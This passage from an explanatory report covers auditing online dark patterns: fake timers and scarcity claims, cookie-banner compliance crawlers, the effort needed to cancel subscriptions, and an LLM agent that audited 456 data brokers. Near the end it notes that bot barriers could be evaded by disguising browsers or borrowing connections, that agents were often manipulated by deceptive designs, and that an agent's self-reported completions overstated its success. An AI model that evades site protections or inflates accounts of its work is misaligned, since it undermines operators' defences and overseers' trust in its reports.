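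A badge that lasts 45 days is suspicious, but it doesn't prove the claim is false. The measures treat "Only 3 left" and "Only 1 left" as the same badge, so the badge could be accurate the whole time for a dress that sells steadily and is restocked in small batches. "Few Left" on a clothing site might refer to a single size. Bansal and colleagues recorded what the shops displayed but couldn't check stock levels, so their results are best used to choose which products to investigate.

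### Rules for testing a claim

An investigator who wants the same verdict every time needs a rule for each kind of claim. These three build on the tests from 2019:

- **Deadline.** At time t, a page offers a product at price p with r left on the clock, so the deadline is D = t + r. The claim is contradicted if a visit after D, but no more than w days after it, finds the product at price p or less.
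- **Stock.** A page shows n units left. The claim is contradicted if n follows from something unrelated to stock, such as a page reload, a fixed schedule or the quantity the visitor searched for. A rise in n is not enough.
- **Recent purchase.** At time t, a message reports a purchase that happened a minutes ago, so the purchase took place at s = t − a. The claim is contradicted if the same purchase turns up later with a different s, or if the page code invents it.

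Passing a test doesn't make a claim true. It means only that the visits so far haven't contradicted it.

Suppose an investigator visits a florist's page for a rose bouquet every four hours. The bouquet normally costs $40.

| Visit | Price | Time left | Deadline (D) | Stock shown | Latest purchase shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 08:00 | $32 | 10 h | Mon 18:00 | 5 | Priya, 10 min ago |
| Mon 12:00 | $32 | 6 h | Mon 18:00 | 4 | Tom, 25 min ago |
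| Mon 16:00 | $32 | 2 h | Mon 18:00 | 3 | Ana, 5 min ago |
| Mon 20:00 | $32 | 22 h | Tue 18:00 | 2 | Priya, 10 min ago |
| Tue 00:00 | $32 | 18 h | Tue 18:00 | 5 | Tom, 25 min ago |
| Tue 04:00 | $32 | 14 h | Tue 18:00 | 4 | Ana, 5 min ago |
| Tue 08:00 | $32 | 10 h | Tue 18:00 | 3 | Priya, 10 min ago |
| Tue 12:00 | $32 | 6 h | Tue 18:00 | 2 | Tom, 25 min ago |

The timer gives the same deadline on the first three visits, as a genuine one would. On the fourth visit, two hours after the sale was due to end, the price is still $32, so the sale did not end at the deadline.

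Purchase notifications take a little longer to check because one repeated name could be a coincidence. If Priya's name appears again on Monday evening, a second customer called Priya could have bought roses. But by Tuesday noon the same three names have reappeared in the same order, with the same number of minutes beside each, so it would be unreasonable to believe they are real customers.

The stock figures are the hardest to judge. Real sales could explain the fall from 5 to 2, and a delivery could explain the return to 5. The second identical fall suggests a schedule, but two cycles could be a coincidence. The investigator should keep watching, read the page code, or try to put six bouquets in the basket when the page lists five. Even if that works, the stock figure might be accurate, because some shops accept orders for goods they haven't received yet.

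### Hard cases

One extension of a sale can't show that the florist knew the deadline was false when setting it. The florist may have sold too few bouquets on Monday and decided that evening to extend the sale. The deadline rule still flags the extension, and customers who rushed to meet the original deadline hurried unnecessarily.

A longer record makes an innocent explanation less likely. The mattress company Emma Sleep advertised a "limited-time" discount on its British website every day for 15 months, from 1 December 2022 to 2 March 2024, usually with a countdown timer, according to the High Court's *Consent Order* (2026). Under the order, the company may not use a timer if a substantially similar promotion on the same or similar products follows within 28 days, or 21 days after a Black Friday sale. This rule sets a value for w and makes the company's reason for extending an offer irrelevant.

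Emma Sleep agreed to the 28-day limit, so it isn't a general legal standard. In July 2026 the court rejected imposing a fixed ratio of full-price to discounted sales on the company as unworkable and unjustified, as Slaughter and May's *High Court's Emma Sleep judgment offers insights into misleading reference prices* (2026) explains. A universal 28-day limit would have similar problems, since a florist might have good reasons for running Valentine's Day and Mother's Day sales less than a month apart.

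Regular restocking can also look like a fake cycle. A florist that gets five bouquets every morning would show 5, 4, 3, 2 day after day. But real sales should happen at irregular times, and different products should sell at different speeds. If the stock count for every type of bouquet drops by one at the same minute, the numbers almost certainly come from a script.

A scarcity claim may be true of one type of hotel room but false of the hotel as a whole. In 2019, the British consumer group Which? checked ten claims of "only 1 room left on our site" on Booking.com, and five gave an inaccurate picture of availability, according to Business Matters' *Watchdog reports that Booking.com still duping customers*. Which?'s *Booking.com still misleading holidaymakers with '1 room left' claims* (2019) reported that the booking page for one London hotel offered another 34 rooms. The Caterer's *Booking.com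 pressure selling* adds that the "last" room was a double with disability access for £232, and that ten other superior doubles were available for £226.

If the claim was about accessible doubles, it may have been true, so the stock rule needs to specify what n counts. *Accommodation booking sites* (2019), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had recommended wording that does this, such as "Only 2 rooms left at this price to book on this site". But a Liverpool guesthouse in the Which? check had "one room left" on a budget double when four identical budget doubles were available at the same price, which is hard to defend on any reading. Travolution's *Booking.com accused of 'flouting' new pressure selling rules* reported Booking.com's reply that it had worked hard to implement its commitments to the CMA. Each of these checks took a single visit, with a click through to the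 booking page.

Some timers run separately for each visitor. Suppose a shop gives each new visitor an hour to use a discount and then withdraws it. A crawler that starts with a clean browser each time is treated as a new customer, so it sees a full hour on every visit and the timer wrongly appears to have reset. The investigator needs two browsers, one that keeps its cookies until the hour is over and one that starts clean. If only the first loses the discount, "your offer ends in one hour" is true but "sale ends in one hour" is false. A timer that restarts whenever the same customer refreshes the page can't be defended as a personal deadline. The CMA suspected Emma Sleep of using such timers, according to Gowling WLG's *Misleading sales practices*.

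### What only the seller's records can settle

Repeated visits can prove that some claims are false, but proving that a stock or activity message is true usually requires the company's own data, which regulators can demand.

In 2022 the New York Attorney General reached a settlement with Fareportal, which runs the travel sites CheapOair and OneTravel. According to Advertising Law Updates' *NYAG Settles With Online Travel Agency Over Use of "Dark Patterns"*, the Attorney General alleged that the top two search results always showed one more ticket "left" than the customer had searched for, so someone looking for two would see "Only 3 tickets left". The sites also allegedly displayed random numbers for how many people were looking at a flight and how many had bought travel insurance. A countdown supposedly showed how long the tickets would last, but Fareportal allegedly wasn't reserving them,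 so someone else could buy them at any moment.

An outsider could have found the ticket formula in a few minutes by searching for one ticket, then two, then three. Proving that the random numbers were made up would have been much harder if they came from Fareportal's server. The company paid $2.6 million and, as Venable (2022) reports, has to display accurate, real-time information.

Records matter even more when the number on the page may be correct. On 4 February 2022, Emma Sleep's site labelled a single mattress "High Demand" and listed 6,458 views in 24 hours. According to the High Court's order, which doesn't dispute the count, the company sold only seven of the mattresses that day and had no shortage of stock, so customers had no reason to rush. The company admitted 55 such messages. Depending on the version of the site, either two visits or 500 were enough to trigger one. An outsider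 could not have learned the sales figures by visiting the site repeatedly, and would have found it very difficult to infer the threshold.

Hungary's competition authority (GVH) fined Booking.com in 2020 partly over messages such as "32 more people are also watching", which it considered likely to put psychological pressure on customers. That objection doesn't depend on whether the messages are true, so testing it would take an experiment on customers rather than a log of visits.

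Outside observation also can't establish why a timer resets. Emma Sleep's Australian business had a timer that restarted during sales, and a programming error could have produced the same log. The Federal Court of Australia found that the conduct came from a deliberate marketing strategy rather than a system error, according to the ACCC's *Bedding supplier Emma Sleep to pay a total of $15m in penalties*. The court found the sales misleading on grounds close to the 2019 test for timers. According to HWL Ebsworth's *False savings and false urgency*, the grounds were that the clock reached zero and reset, or that a similar discount continued after the campaign ended.

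In Britain, Emma Sleep says it gave the CMA sales data and internal documents, and changed its timers and demand messages in December 2022, within weeks of the investigation opening. The 2026 order nevertheless covers conduct up to March 2024. It also requires the company to give the CMA a dataset by 20 December 2026 covering the timers and high-demand claims it used over five months and the products it offered for sale.

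## Auditing cookie consent banners

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the visitor's own browser, so anyone can count the cookies a site sets. Cookies can keep a customer logged in or let an advertising company recognise the same person on many websites. Consent banners, which ask permission for this kind of tracking, have become the most studied setting for dark patterns. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 earlier studies.

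European law also helps, because it sets conditions that a program can check. The ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. A florist can remember what is in a customer's basket without asking, but it can't set advertising cookies. The GDPR adds that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* drew more concrete conditions from legislation, court rulings and regulators' guidance, including these:

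- The site sets no tracking cookies until the visitor agrees.
- Ignoring the banner and carrying on browsing doesn't count as agreeing.
- No optional box is ticked in advance.
- Visitors can refuse on the same layer of the banner where they can accept.
- Withdrawing consent is as easy as giving it.

None of these depends on what the designer intended or what the visitor believed.

In September 2019, the team's crawler visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. It found 680 that used one of five large consent management platforms, companies that supply ready-made banners. Only 11.8% of the 680 met the team's minimum legal requirements. The crawler could read only those five companies' banners, and it recorded their design without checking which cookies the sites set.

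### Finding the banner

In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) present a tool that handles banners from any supplier and also checks the cookies. They ran it from German internet addresses on 97,090 websites popular in 15 European countries.

Web pages have no standard label for a cookie banner, so the tool has to search for one. It starts with a public list of page elements that ad blockers use to hide banners, and adds any element that the page's code places on top of the others. It keeps only elements that contain the word "cookie" in a sentence with a verb, which rules out footer links such as "Cookie policy". On 500 sites that the researchers checked by hand, it found 86.9% of the banners with no false positives.

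Gundelach and Herrmann (2023), in *Cookiescanner*, compared several methods on 1,000 websites, 469 of which had a banner.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "cookie", then move outwards through the page code until a button appears | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Search for "cookie", then trace the outline of the surrounding box in a screenshot | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Ad-blocking list "EasyList Cookie" | 0.99 | 0.70 |
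| Ad-blocking list "I don't care about cookies" | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Language model (BERT) | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The language model recognised English banners almost perfectly when given the right piece of text. It did badly on whole pages because it handled only English and because the program that selected its text often left out the banner. Searching for "cookie" worked better because nearly all banners contain the word, even in other languages.

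### Pressing the buttons

Bouhoula and colleagues trained another BERT model to classify everything a visitor can click as "accept", "reject", "close", "save", "settings" or "other". It was 95.1% accurate on 2,353 labelled texts from British websites. The tool then tests the labels by clicking, and discards a "reject" label if the banner stays open. It also opens the settings to look for options on the next layer.

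Rasaii, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cookieverse*, used word lists to find the buttons on consent banners. Their tool, BannerClick, pressed the correct "accept" button on 430 of 444 banners. On 13 of the other 14, it pressed a button with a label such as "NOT accept", because the label contained the word it was searching for. BannerClick was only 87% accurate at refusing cookies, mainly because some banners make visitors deselect several options.

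When BannerClick can't find a "reject" button, it tries to call the reject-all function that some suppliers build into their banners. This is useful for studying what happens after a refusal, but ordinary visitors can't do it, so BannerClick's success rate overstates how easily people can refuse.

Cookiescanner, Gundelach and Herrmann's tool, clicks each button and compares screenshots instead of reading the labels, on the assumption that accepting and refusing both close the banner and reveal the same page. It found only 93 of 246 options for declining or closing, because advertisements and pop-ups changed between screenshots. It was much better at detecting colour differences, finding 249 of the 329 banners with differently coloured buttons.

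### Recording the cookies

A crawler that never clicks on consent banners can miss many of the cookies a site sets. BannerClick recorded 5.5 times as many third-party cookies (those belonging to companies other than the site's owner) after it accepted a banner.

Bouhoula and colleagues' tool tries up to five responses to the cookie banner on each site, using a clean browser for each response: accepting, refusing, closing the banner, saving the default settings, or doing nothing. It then opens several other pages on the site and scrolls to the bottom of each, because some cookies appear only during browsing.

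Cookies don't come with reliable labels, so a further model estimates their purpose from features such as names, expiry dates and how random their contents look. The tool counts a site as tracking visitors only if the model assigns at least two cookies to analytics or advertising. In a test on 3,000 sites, requiring two cookies instead of one raised precision from 96.6% to 98.7% but lowered recall from 98.4% to 91.8%. The team accepted the lower recall because it wanted a dependable minimum figure.

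### Comparing the record with the rules

Finally, a decision tree compares each site's behaviour with the legal conditions. For example, if the tool presses "reject" and still records tracking cookies, it reports an ignored refusal. The tool reported at least one potential violation on 72.2% of the 85,443 sites it crawled successfully. The precision and recall figures come from the 500 sites the team checked by hand.

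| Finding | Share of sites | Sites included | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No banner | 32.0% | Those with tracking cookies | 78.1% | 94.3% |
| No "reject" button | 56.7% | Those with an "accept" button | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| Tracking after "reject" | 65.4% | Those with a "reject" button | 90.7% | 62.8% |
| Tracking before any choice | 73.4% | Those with a banner | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| Tracking after "close" | 77.5% | Those with a "close" button | 94.7% | 58.1% |
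| Tracking purposes not mentioned | 26.1% | Those with a banner | 97.5% | 90.6% |
| Buttons differ in colour or lettering | 67.7% | Those with both options on the first layer | 100% | 72.0% |

The tool missed about a third of the sites without a "reject" button, mostly because it reports this problem only where it has found an "accept" button. Dropping that requirement would have raised recall to 88.2% and lowered precision to 85.6%. Sites missed for this reason are also absent from the total used to calculate the 56.7% figure, so the true share isn't necessarily much higher.

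The most serious finding is that sites tracked users who had refused consent, which a screenshot can't show. Popular sites tended to offer a "reject" button more often, but those that had one also tended to ignore it more often. Among the thousand most popular sites in each country, 54.6% had no "reject" button, and 70.1% of those with one ignored it. In the least popular group, 63.8% had no button, and 57.2% of those with one ignored it.

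The rate of violations an audit finds depends heavily on the evidence it examines. A 2020 study by Célestin Matte and colleagues checked the record each site keeps of a visitor's choice, and found ignored refusals on 5% of sites that followed an advertising industry standard. Bouhoula and colleagues later examined all the cookies on sites that followed the same standard and found ignored refusals on 81.9%. Some sites may have changed between the two studies, but a site can also record a refusal correctly and still track the visitor.

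The tool's test for unequal buttons is cruder because it doesn't check which button is more prominent. Its perfect precision means only that the buttons it flagged did look different. The test could therefore flag a banner that highlights the option to decline, and Gundelach and Herrmann came across one such banner.

*DarkDialogs* (Kirkman, Vaniea and Woods, 2023) defines ten dark patterns in banner design that a program can measure. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) rebuilds these tests and gives the cut-offs. For instance, a banner counts as obstructing the page if it covers more than 60% of the window, and its text counts as too complex if it scores 50 or less on the Flesch scale, where lower scores mean harder reading. The DarkDialogs program classified dark patterns with 99% accuracy on hand-labelled banners. It then found 3,744 dark patterns in 2,417 banners from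 10,992 websites, although *Collected cookie dialogs and dark patterns* (Kirkman and Vaniea, 2022) notes that people checked only the smaller sets of sites. With rules this exact, high accuracy shows that the program measures banners correctly, but not that a banner becomes manipulative once it covers more than 60% of the window.

Singh and colleagues add nine more patterns, including refusals that don't stop tracking and consent that is hard to withdraw. They also count any banner that doesn't explain what a cookie is, though they concede the law doesn't always explicitly require this. A total that includes such banners measures good practice as well as compliance.

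Regulators don't always agree on the rules. According to Nouwens and colleagues, Denmark's regulator considers a green "accept" button an unlawful nudge, while few others have a view on colour. France's regulator treats closing a banner as a refusal, but Sweden's doesn't. Bouhoula and colleagues warn that courts and regulators should not impose fines based on their tool's output until someone has confirmed the violation by hand.

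### Six years of archived banners

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used the same tool on archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. They replayed the copies from two web archives, covering 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

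The paper calls this share the compliance rate, but the test is lenient. A site passes if it has a "reject" button on any layer, even if visitors have to search the settings for it, and the team didn't test whether the buttons worked. If these sites had ignored refusals as often as those in Bouhoula and colleagues' crawl, only about 11% of the 2,479 would have had a working "reject" button in 2024.

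The archives also missed many banners, partly because they hadn't saved all the code that loads them. Replayed pages showed only 53.2% of the banners that the researchers found by hand. The missing banners came from a range of suppliers, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The tool's precision and recall figures come from live websites, and it may perform worse on archived pages.

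Dimova and colleagues compared compliance in 23 countries with each regulator's actions. Compliance correlated at 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance on banners, and at 0.42 with the number of cases it had brought. The paper's country figures imply that compliance over the six years averaged about 19% in countries with guidance and about 10% in those without.

Those averages include years before the guidance came out. Austria and Belgium published their guidance only in 2023, so it can't explain most of their results. Slovakia had no guidance and no recorded cases, yet 42.7% of its banners had a "reject" option by 2024, slightly more than in France.

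The timing of events in France is better evidence that regulators can change banners. On 31 December 2021 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their banners had no "reject" button beside "accept". Dimova and colleagues report that compliance among French sites increased by 16% by March 2022 and by a further 22% by September, after Google announced in April that it would redesign its banner. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL published recommendations in 2020, or when the grace period for following them ended in March 2021. Fines seem to have improved compliance in France when guidance alone had not, although the correlations across countries are stronger for guidance.

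Only 81 sites in the French sample had a banner throughout the study, and "reject" buttons were spreading across Europe in 2022 anyway. One of the paper's authors also works for the CNIL. Pressure came from the campaign group noyb as well as from regulators. In 2021, noyb complained about more than 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, a large supplier. The share of OneTrust banners with a "reject" option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

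Nouwens and colleagues examined 254,148 websites in 31 countries and found that 67% had a consent banner but only 15% were minimally compliant. They saw little evidence that regulators' guidance or fines had made a difference, while the choice of consent platform explained 18% of the variation in compliance.

Dimova and colleagues also found large differences between platforms. In 2024, 55% of banners from Cookiebot had a "reject" option, compared with 13% of those from Cookies Consent and 27% of those that didn't come from a known platform. But compliance had risen at similar times on sites with and without a platform, so they credit website owners with most of the improvement. A platform's default settings can still strongly affect how its banners look, even if platforms didn't start the trend towards "reject" buttons.

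### Cookies left over from other sites

A clean browser makes an audit repeatable, but people usually arrive at a website with cookies from earlier browsing. In *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) used an improved version of BannerClick to accept banners on about 5,900 websites. They kept the cookies and then visited about 5,100 other sites that let visitors refuse cookies. On about half of these sites, the browser sent at least one of the old cookies to a tracking company before BannerClick had clicked anything.

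Suppose someone accepts cookies on a news site, and an advertising company stores the identifier "123" in their browser. They then visit a florist's website that contains an image from the same company. The browser requests the image and automatically sends "123" with the request, so the company can connect the two visits even though the visitor hasn't answered the florist's banner. An audit that starts with a clean browser and looks only for new cookies could miss this tracking.

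Refusing cookies on the second site had no effect until the page reloaded, when the browser stopped sending about 25% of the old cookies. Turning on Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks sites not to share personal data, reduced the number by an average of 30% before the user clicked anything. About 60% of the cookies had at least ten days left before they expired.

These results suggest that a banner may not fully control tracking on its own site. The visitor agreed to the cookie, but on another website. The ePrivacy Directive covers reading information from a device as well as storing it, so the florist may still need to obtain consent itself. A regulator would have to decide how to divide responsibility among the florist, the news site and the advertising company.

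Of the more than 5,900 sites where the tool accepted a banner, 90 set over 35% of the leftover cookies. All 90 had banners that gave visitors a choice between accepting tracking and paying.

### Accept or pay

In *Thou Shalt Not Reject*, Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser (2023) counted accept-or-pay banners by searching banners for prices and words such as "subscribe". They found such banners on 280 of 45,222 websites, after removing five false alarms by hand. The overall rate was 0.6%, but it was 8.5% among Germany's thousand most popular sites. More than a quarter of the 280 were news and media sites.

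About 90% of the sites charged €4 a month or less. Visitors who accepted tracking received a median of 43 tracking cookies, compared with one on sites with ordinary banners. On the sites of one subscription company, contentpass, paying subscribers received no tracking cookies, while people who accepted tracking received an average of 16.

Singh and colleagues classify these banners as a dark pattern called "opt-out pricing". They argue that consent is freely given under the GDPR only if people can refuse without detriment, and that having to pay is a detriment. Publishers reply that a paid version without advertising gives readers a clear choice. National regulators disagreed on the question in 2023.

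A banner that openly states the price of refusing tracking doesn't deceive anyone, and publishers have to fund their journalism. But a reader who visits many sites may face a fee on each, and accepting tracking doesn't always give free access. Stenwreth, Täng and Morel (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)*, identified 93 websites with a "double paywall", where visitors who accept tracking then meet another paywall.

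A crawler can record the price on an accept-or-pay banner and count the cookies, but it can't determine whether charging €3 a month leaves users free to refuse. Bouhoula and colleagues' decision tree reports a violation when a banner has an "accept" button but no "reject" button, so it would probably flag most accept-or-pay banners. If a court ruled that paying was a valid way to refuse, those reports would become false positives without any change to the banners or the software.

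## Walking through sign-up, cancellation and data-request flows

Most visitors can deal with a consent banner in one or two clicks, but some dark patterns build up over many pages. Suppose a florist sells a weekly bouquet subscription that takes three clicks to start. To cancel, customers must find a link under "Delivery preferences", answer a survey, turn down a half-price offer and phone the shop during office hours. Honest businesses also use surveys, discounts and phone calls, so a screenshot of any one page would look harmless. The problem is that cancelling is much harder than signing up, and a detector can measure that difference only by going through both processes.

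Mathur and colleagues' crawler never bought anything, so it couldn't test cancellation. The team identified "hard to cancel" cases by reading shops' terms of service. In one case, customers could end a "cancel anytime" membership only by phone. This method misses any obstacle that the terms don't mention.

Other tricks depend on the order of the screens. Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Staying at the Roach Motel*, recorded one on the website of the German newspaper Rheinische Post. The first cancellation page has a white "Cancel subscription" button and a yellow "Manage subscription" button. On the next page, the button for cancelling is yellow and the white one takes the customer back. A customer who presses the white button again may leave the process by mistake. A detector that analyzed only the second page would probably not flag it, because the page highlights the option the customer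 wants.

Gray, Mildner and Gairola (2023), in *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"*, used Amazon's cancellation process to develop a method for mapping dark patterns over time. *Deception by Design* (2026) applies this method to a McDonald's ordering kiosk, following a customer in a hurry through 12 screens. It looks for dark patterns on each screen, then at how they accumulate. On the last four screens, the customer has to get past offers of extra food, cancellation prompts and a donation request, each of which would be a minor annoyance on its own.

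### What an interaction trace records

An interaction trace is the recorded sequence of pages, actions and responses in one walk through a service. The traces in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) include the pages visited, the available branches, the form fields a user must fill in and any demands for proof of identity. Every finding also needs a web address and the wording on the page, so that someone else can check it by hand.

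The simplest measure from a trace is the number of clicks, but researchers count them differently. Sheil and colleagues leave out clicks that choose a survey answer from a menu. Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process*, leave out clicks on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that test whether a visitor is human. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Available but Not Usable*, count every tap that produces a response, including taps that go back to an earlier screen. The same process could therefore take six clicks in one study and eight in another.

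Who walks through the service matters even more. Dong and colleagues recorded the shortest routes through the settings of four social media apps, then watched 11 teenagers attempt the same tasks.

| Task | Shortest route (clicks) | Teenagers' average (clicks) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a TikTok account | 5 | 10.6 |
| Delete an Instagram account | 13 | 19.7 |
| Set a screen-time limit on YouTube | 4 | 13.0 |

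Each average comes from only three to seven attempts, some with hints from a researcher, but it is still clear that most people need more effort than an expert who already knows the route. The expert's walkthrough measures the least effort a design can require. One teenager who had deleted an Instagram account before still couldn't find the setting. The team also rated difficulty separately from length, since a long route with clear labels can be easier than a short one with a misleading menu.

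A trace that ends at the last click can also miss obstacles that come later. The apps that let the researchers delete an account waited 30 days before deleting it permanently. Logging back in during that time could cancel the request, and the user would have to start again.

### Cancelling 67 news subscriptions

Sheil and colleagues invented five customers, one each in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Texas and California. They chose ten popular news sites for each country and had the European customers try the American sites as well. They used a virtual private network (VPN) to make each customer appear to be connecting from their home location, and paid with virtual cards that had low limits. In January and February 2023, the team took out 67 subscriptions on 34 websites, recorded the screen throughout, and cancelled every subscription before a second payment was due.

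The team cancelled 63 of the 67 online and the other four by phone. These are the results for each customer's own country:

| Customer | Sites | Average clicks to subscribe | Average clicks to cancel online | Sites with an exit survey | Sites that required a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 9 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8 | 1 |
| Britain | 8 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5 | 1 |
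| Texas | 9 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 9 | 1 |
| California | 9 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 8 | 0 |

Cancelling took more clicks than subscribing everywhere, but on average only one to two and a half more. These averages exclude sites that required a phone call, so if Bloomberg had replaced its ten-click cancellation process with a phone number, the American averages would have improved.

Click counts also capture little of what each step involves. Cancelling The Daily Wire took only four clicks, one of the lowest counts in the study, but customers had to answer three survey questions and type the word "CONFIRM". Cancelling Bloomberg took ten clicks through a chatbot that asked for the customer's name, offered discounts and asked why they were leaving.

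The Wall Street Journal provides the best comparison between places. The Californian customer cancelled online in five clicks, while the Texan and British customers had to phone. The product was the same, so the difference between the two states probably reflects California's stricter cancellation rules, although Sheil and colleagues caution that market conditions may also explain differences between places. Three of the four cancellation calls took about three minutes, and the fourth, to the Dutch newspaper NRC, took more than ten, mostly on hold. The phone number was often easier to find than a cancel button, but calling can be a serious obstacle for people who have a hearing impairment or find phone calls stressful.

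Some pages could have cost an inattentive customer money. When the British customer tried to leave the Financial Times, the site preselected an annual subscription, and clicking "Confirm change" would have bought it. The cancel button was at the bottom of the page. The Washington Post, by contrast, made "Continue to cancel" the more prominent choice.

One junior researcher, who worked mainly in English, coded the recordings with the help of machine translation, and senior colleagues reviewed the results. The findings also go out of date quickly. By December 2023, for example, one of the researchers could no longer cancel a New York Times subscription online.

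Studies that use real accounts are expensive and slow. The 67 subscriptions cost €412.90, about €6 each, and took one person about two months. At that rate, a study of 10,000 subscriptions would cost over €60,000 and take one person about 25 years. Another 13 attempts to subscribe failed, for reasons including rejected payment cards and demands for a real local address. The method also involves some deception. The researchers used invented identities and didn't tell phone staff about the study, so they kept the calls short.

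### An AI agent visits 456 data brokers

An AI agent might be able to do this work more cheaply. Sun and colleagues tested one on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The CCPA gives Californians the right to find out what information a business holds about them. Requests are free, and an auditor can see most of the process without submitting one. California keeps a public register of data brokers, and 456 of those listed had working websites.

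To create the ground truth, a researcher in California went through the request process at 100 randomly chosen brokers, using real personal details but stopping before the final submission. Two annotators then applied a two-step test to the recordings:

1. Does the process violate reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity?
2. If it does, how does it get in the user's way?

The answer to the second question determines the category, so friction alone isn't enough to assign one. For example, a privacy policy might invite requests "via email or webform" but give no email address, while the only working form is behind a link labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The missing address would count as conflicting or hidden information, depending on whether it appears elsewhere in the policy. The misleading link would be a separate dark pattern.

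The annotators had studied the same definitions, but when they independently labelled the first 20 brokers, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.52. After discussing their disagreements, they labelled another 20 and reached 0.74. Because these were new cases, the improvement suggests that the discussion changed how they applied the definitions. One annotator then labelled the remaining 60 alone. The team kept the eight dark patterns that occurred at least 20 times and dropped six rarer ones.

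The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 to control a Chrome browser and could read page code and screenshots. It had to find the privacy pages, list the ways to submit a request, open the form and reveal all its fields, filling in invented details where necessary. For each of the eight patterns, it reported whether the pattern was present and quoted evidence from the page.

Sun and colleagues tried four sets of instructions, each adding something to the one before:

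| Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| Plus the role of an auditor for a regulator | 49.9% | 73.3% | 59.4% |
| Plus worked examples | 79.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning in the examples | 88.0% | 74.4% | 80.7% |

Telling the model that it was an auditor produced more alarms, but many of the extra ones were false. The worked examples made by far the biggest difference, mainly by reducing false alarms. The last improvement was so small that it could be due to chance.

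The final score may overstate how well the agent performs on unfamiliar websites. The team based many of the worked examples on the 100 labelled brokers, removed the identifying details, and then tested the agent on the same 100. Testing it on a separate set of labelled brokers would have shown how much this overlap raised the score.

Performance also varied widely by pattern:

| Dark pattern | Example | Precision | Recall |
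|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prominence | A sign-up banner draws attention away from the request link | 84.0% | 100% |
| Adding steps | Users must send a separate request for each email address | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Creating barriers | The form demands biometric verification | 91.3% | 85.7% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | A link to "privacy requests" leads only to an opt-out form | 94.1% | 76.2% |
| Information without context | Instructions appear only under "Contact Us" | 93.3% | 75.7% |
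| Privacy maze | Several pages each contain part of the instructions | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Conflicting information | One page accepts requests by email, another only by form | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Hidden information | A link looks like ordinary text | 85.0% | 40.5% |

The agent did best when one page contained all the evidence. To find a privacy maze or conflicting information, it had to compare pages it had visited at different times. Sun and colleagues suspect that it lost earlier details as the record of its visit grew, and suggest keeping a separate list of important facts. Hidden information was often inside sections that the agent hadn't expanded. The agent may also fail to notice that a link is disguised, because the page code marks it as a link even when a person would see plain text.

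When the agent correctly identified a dark pattern, its explanation cited real evidence and the right kind of obstacle 98.5% of the time. A human reviewer could therefore quickly check the cases it flagged, but this would not reveal the ones it missed.

Those missed cases distort estimates of how common each pattern is. Among the 356 brokers without human labels, the agent reported hidden information in 21.1% of the request processes it completed. If its precision and recall were the same as in the test, the true share would be about 44% (21.1% × 0.85 / 0.405). The paper also gives 21.1% as the ground truth for the 100 labelled brokers, but this seems to be the agent's count, because the paper's accuracy figures imply that the annotators found hidden information in about 45% of cases. For creating barriers, the most common pattern, the same correction raises the agent's figure only from 48.6%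 to about 52%.

### What stopped the agent

The browser software reported that the agent had completed its task at 95% of the labelled brokers and 89% of the others, but some of these runs had ended before the agent opened the later pages of a form. Sun and colleagues therefore required the agent to report specific problems and reclassified runs with serious ones as failures, which reduced the completion rates to 87% and 79%. These figures may still be too high because they depend on the agent's own reports of problems.

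| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Browser crashes, network problems and timeouts | 26.7% |
| CAPTCHAs and other barriers to bots | 25.8% |
| Form fields or steps that the agent didn't reveal | 24.4% |
| No request process found | 10.1% |
| Instructions in PDFs or other unusable formats | 7.8% |
| Errors in the agent's planning or output | 5.1% |

Better software might fix the crashes and incomplete forms, but the barriers to bots raise an ethical problem. Researchers can often get past them by disguising the browser or sending traffic through other people's connections. Sun and colleagues chose not to because this would undermine websites' protection against abusive bots. They also kept the number of visits low and never submitted a request, to avoid creating work for the companies.

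These limits affect the results as well as the number of sites covered. The accuracy scores include only completed runs, and companies that block bots may design their request forms differently from those that don't. When the agent couldn't find a way to make a request, the team counted that as a failure, not a dark pattern. This was cautious, because a broken link or a badly written instruction to the agent could have been responsible. But some of those brokers may have been the worst cases in the sample because they hid the process so well.

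Each audit cost about $0.52, or less than $240 for all 456 brokers. Sun and colleagues recommend using agents to select cases for people to review. The study ran one model once on each website, so it doesn't show how much the verdicts would vary between models or runs.

Sending an agent to cancel paid subscriptions would be harder. The agent would need a real account at each company, and a wrong click on a page like the Financial Times's could buy another year's subscription. The agent might also be manipulated by the design it was supposed to report, as agents in *DECEPTICON* usually were when they faced obstruction.

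### After the request is sent

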